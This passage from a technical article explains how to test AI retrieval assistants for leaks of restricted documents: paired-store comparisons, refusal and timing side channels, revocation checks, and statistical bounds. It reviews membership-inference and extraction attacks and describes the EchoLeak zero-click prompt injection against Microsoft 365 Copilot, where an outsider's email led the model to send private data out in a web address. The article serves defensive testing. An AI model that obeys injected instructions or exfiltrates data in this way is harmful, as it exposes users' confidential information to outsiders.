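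Suppose the hidden documents raise the probability of a refusal from 10% to 12%. The tester would need about 3,800 answers from each store to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase at the usual 5% significance level. If the increase occurs because D1 has dropped out of Bob's context, the tester can find that by comparing just one context from each store.

Some differences between contexts have harmless causes, such as the time of day, which the tester can remove by setting the clock to the same time in both runs. Other differences look harmless but leak information. For example, if the pipeline numbers documents in the order they arrive, D2 might be number 2 in one store and number 40 in the other. That number depends on documents Bob can't read, so the tester should report the difference rather than mask it.

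If the contexts match exactly and nothing else the model uses depends on the hidden documents, the answers have the same distribution. The paired test can't check whether the model's weights depend on those documents. If the firm has fine-tuned the model on D3, the same model answers for both stores and may reveal the notes equally often with either. To detect this, the tester would have to compare the deployed model with one trained without D3, or inspect the list of training data.

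Some vendors don't let customers see the context. The tester can then compare only the outputs, and needs many more trials to reach a weaker conclusion.

### Counts, citations, refusals and delays

Even when the contexts match, the rest of the interface can leak information, so the tester should also compare the number of sources displayed, their titles and order, and any links or error messages. *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* (Bertram, 2026) gives a procedure for one product, in which the tester runs the same prompt before and after the administrator turns on a policy against processing labelled files. It lists citations, titles and uploads among the remaining leaks. A title alone can reveal a secret. In the comedy sketch that prompted John's article, an employee learns that she is losing her job from a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share".

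The tester should compare the frequency and wording of refusals, since "I can't share that" suggests that a document exists and "I found nothing" doesn't. The test should also use every language the assistant supports. Liu and colleagues describe a filter that blocked English-language attempts to extract text but still allowed 7.5% leakage on Arabic questions and 17.5% on Swahili ones.

Delays are easiest to compare inside the pipeline. Suppose the hidden documents make each search 8 milliseconds slower, and the total time to answer has a standard deviation of half a second. Detecting the difference from outside would take about 61,000 requests to each store, with the same significance level and chance of success as before. If the search time has a standard deviation of a millisecond, timing the search directly would take only a handful of requests. The tester can then decide whether someone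 with Bob's access could make enough requests to detect the delay from outside. The requests should alternate between the stores in random order, because otherwise a busy hour on the server could look like a leak.

Caches require a test with two users. The tester starts both stores with empty caches, has Alice ask the same question in each, and then has Bob ask it. Bob's answer and waiting time should not depend on the store. Repeating the test in a single store, with and without Alice's question, checks whether Bob can detect what Alice does. This is a different policy, closer to Goguen and Meseguer's original definition. A shared cache of answers based only on D1 could pass the first test and fail the second, because Bob gets a quick answer whenever Alice has already asked the question.

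### After someone loses access

A pipeline that passes these tests on a fresh store may fail once permissions change. To test revocation, the tester lets Carol ask about the quotation, removes her from D4's readers, and has her ask again in a new conversation. The tester then compares the resulting context with the context from a store where she never had access to D4. Repeating the question until the two match measures how long the revocation takes. If the policy requires revocation to take effect immediately, a pipeline whose contexts don't match until the next morning fails the test.

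The test uses a new conversation because Carol's old one legitimately contains what she read before. The policy should specify whether the assistant may keep using that history. The tester should also check saved answers, the assistant's long-term memory, and any summary that used D4, since each may have its own copy of the old permissions.

To test deletion, the tester should compare the store after deletion with one that never contained the document. Comparing the store before and after deletion would show that something changed, but not that every trace was gone. For example, leftover vectors in the index might still alter Bob's results. The tester should then restore a recent backup and run the test again, because restoring an index can bring back deleted documents and old permissions.

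### How much a clean result proves

Suppose each trial has a probability p of revealing a difference. The probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Independent trials with no difference | 95% upper bound on the rate per trial |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18.1% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
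| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A pipeline that shows no leaks in 1,000 trials could still leak on about one question in 330. At that rate, a firm whose staff ask 10,000 questions a day would have about 30 leaks a day. Lowering the upper bound on the leak rate to one in a million would take about three million trials without a leak.

The same arithmetic applies to published comparisons. Budigi and Sirigiri report leak rates of 0.2% and zero for their two database designs, based on two leaks in the first and none in the second. If both designs leaked equally often, there would be a one in four chance that both leaks came from the first. The count is therefore weak evidence that the second design is safer, and an argument about how that design works is better evidence.

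The trials also have to be independent. Asking 20 questions 50 times each produces 1,000 results, but if each question either always leaks or never does, the tester has only 20 independent trials and the bound is about 14%. Comparing contexts helps here too. When retrieval is deterministic, one comparison settles a question for that pair of stores, so the tester can use the remaining effort on new questions.

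Even with independent trials, the bound applies only to questions drawn in the same way as those in the test, not to questions chosen by an attacker searching for a leak. Suppose one question in a million reveals D3 every time. A random test of 1,000 questions has a 0.1% chance of including it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly. Testers should also let people or programs adapt their questions to the replies, since Liu and colleagues' simulated attacker recovered few facts until its third question. If such an attacker finds no leak, that result can't be converted into a probability of leakage, because another attacker may use a better strategy.

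### What published evaluations measure

Published research is of limited help to a firm choosing a product, because most of it measures something other than disclosure. Liu and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found 118 papers that propose a defence for a retrieval pipeline and report a measurement of protection or attribution. Trained annotators then classified each paper by the main thing it measured. Only 21 papers (17.8%) mainly measured whether protected content reached a user or whether an attacker could reconstruct it. The largest group, 47 papers, mainly measured whether a pipeline resists manipulation or credits the right sources, and a pipeline can do both perfectly while still quoting D4 to Bob.

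A description of a defence doesn't show what its developers measured. For example, papers on defences that rewrite retrieved passages before the model reads them fall into six of the survey's seven categories.

The attackers in these studies are usually weak. In 51 papers, the attacker can ask only one question, and in another 25 there is no interaction. Only 11 let the attacker ask several questions and adapt them to the replies. Only 16 consider an attacker who is an authorised user, as Bob is. The most common test collections are general question-answering sets, such as Natural Questions, which contain few secrets to leak.

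Under these conditions, 108 of the 118 papers (92%) report that their defence improved protection, and one reports that protection got worse. Liu and colleagues warn that these results don't show the problem is nearly solved. They had serious concerns about the treatment of uncertainty in 72 papers, which gave single figures without confidence intervals or repeated runs. Defences were also almost always tested by their own developers.

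Defences failed more often in papers that measured disclosure directly. Attackers who adapted their questions recovered protected content in 38% of the papers that measured copied text and 33% of those that measured personal identifiers, compared with 4% of papers on blocking access to documents. The first two groups contain only 14 papers in total, so their percentages represent about five failures. Part of the gap may come from what the papers counted, because a test that records only whether a filter blocked a document would miss facts that leak another way.

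### Attacks on a shared store

Much of the research on extraction is about how much a user can get out of a store when the pipeline may retrieve any of it. Bodea and colleagues distinguish data extraction, in which the attacker reconstructs protected content, from membership inference, in which the attacker learns whether a particular item is in the store.

Liu and colleagues report several results for defences against extraction:

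- A method that backtracks whenever the model starts to write a protected name still had a context leakage rate of 24.3%.
- Anonymising the retrieved text left leakage rates of 0.17 on medical conversations and 0.33 on a collection of company emails.
- Discarding passages outside a safe range of similarity to the question reduced copying, but cut the answers' ROUGE-L score from 0.39 to 0.13.

These figures are based on different measures, so they can't be used to rank the methods. But they suggest that a firm can't put restricted documents in an open store and rely on later steps to hide them.

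*Riddle Me This! Stealthy Membership Inference for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a membership inference attack that asks ordinary-looking questions which the assistant can answer only if the target document is present. The attack needs 30 questions and costs less than $0.02 per document. When each method was set to wrongly report 1% of absent documents as present, this attack correctly identified about twice as many stored documents as earlier ones. Simple detectors flagged the earlier attacks' prompts up to about 76 times more often, so an operator can't count on spotting this attack's questions in the logs.

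An attacker could check 10,000 candidate documents for under $200. But if only ten of them were in the store, a 1% error rate would wrongly flag about 100 documents, far more than the attack could correctly identify. The attack is more dangerous when the attacker already has reason to suspect that a document exists, as Bob does with the cancellation notes.

The attack works by bringing the target document into the context, so it fails if the pipeline removes D3 before ranking. Results on shared stores therefore don't contradict the proof for filtered retrieval, but the attack's questions can test whether a real filter works. A tester can write 30 questions for each hidden document and run them against both stores.

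Arceo and Narsing's probes across tenants come closer to testing real permissions. But the probes used synthetic documents and clean labels, whereas a deployed system has exceptions, old folders and several routes for data to leave.

### Failures in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025, the security start-up Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Goldman (2025) reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, which requires no action from the victim. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and describes it as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network.

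Willison (2025) places EchoLeak in a family of attacks that had already affected a dozen products. In these attacks, an outsider gets instructions into the model's context, the model reads private data, and a web address carries the data to the outsider's server. The Decoder reports that Microsoft learned of the flaw in January 2025 and issued a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May. Microsoft said that no customers were affected, according to the same article.

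As with the attack on ChatGPT's stored memories, permission checks on retrieval would not have stopped this attack. The system failed Anderson's requirement that a monitor check every access, because no effective check stopped private text from leaving in a web address. The researchers, quoted in TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, emphasised trust instead, arguing that an email with low privileges should not be able to interact with privileged data. Either that restriction or an effective check on outgoing text could have stopped the attack.

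A paired test with Bob as the observer would miss this kind of leak. The tester has to treat the outsider as the observer and compare two stores that contain the same outside emails but different private documents. The outgoing network requests should be the same for both stores.

Microsoft reported another flaw like EchoLeak in June 2026. The company's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, describes a critical command injection that could disclose information. Microsoft had already fixed it and knew of no exploitation. The advisory doesn't identify the check that failed, so customers can't tell whether their own tests would have caught the flaw.

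Customers first reported a different failure, with no attacker involved, on 21 January 2026. Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential even though customers had set policies to prevent this. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes a service advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

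A Microsoft spokesperson told ITPro that the Copilot bug gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, although Copilot should have excluded the protected content. A notice about the bug appeared on an IT support dashboard at NHS England. *Microsoft Copilot Chat exposes confidential emails of users* (Shrivastava, 2026) cites a BBC report in which NHS England said that the emails had remained available only to their authors and that no patient data had been exposed.

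Under reader labels alone, this would not be a leak, because users could already read the emails they had written. The broken policy restricted what could enter the model's context. The monitor again missed some accesses, this time because the restriction had no effect in two folders. A tester of such a policy must treat labelled emails as hidden from Copilot, even when the user may open them, and check that changing those emails leaves the context unchanged.

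The test also has to cover each folder separately. If 2% of a firm's labelled emails were in the affected folders, a random sample of 50 would have a 36% chance of including none of them. Placing one labelled email in each folder would have exposed the bug.
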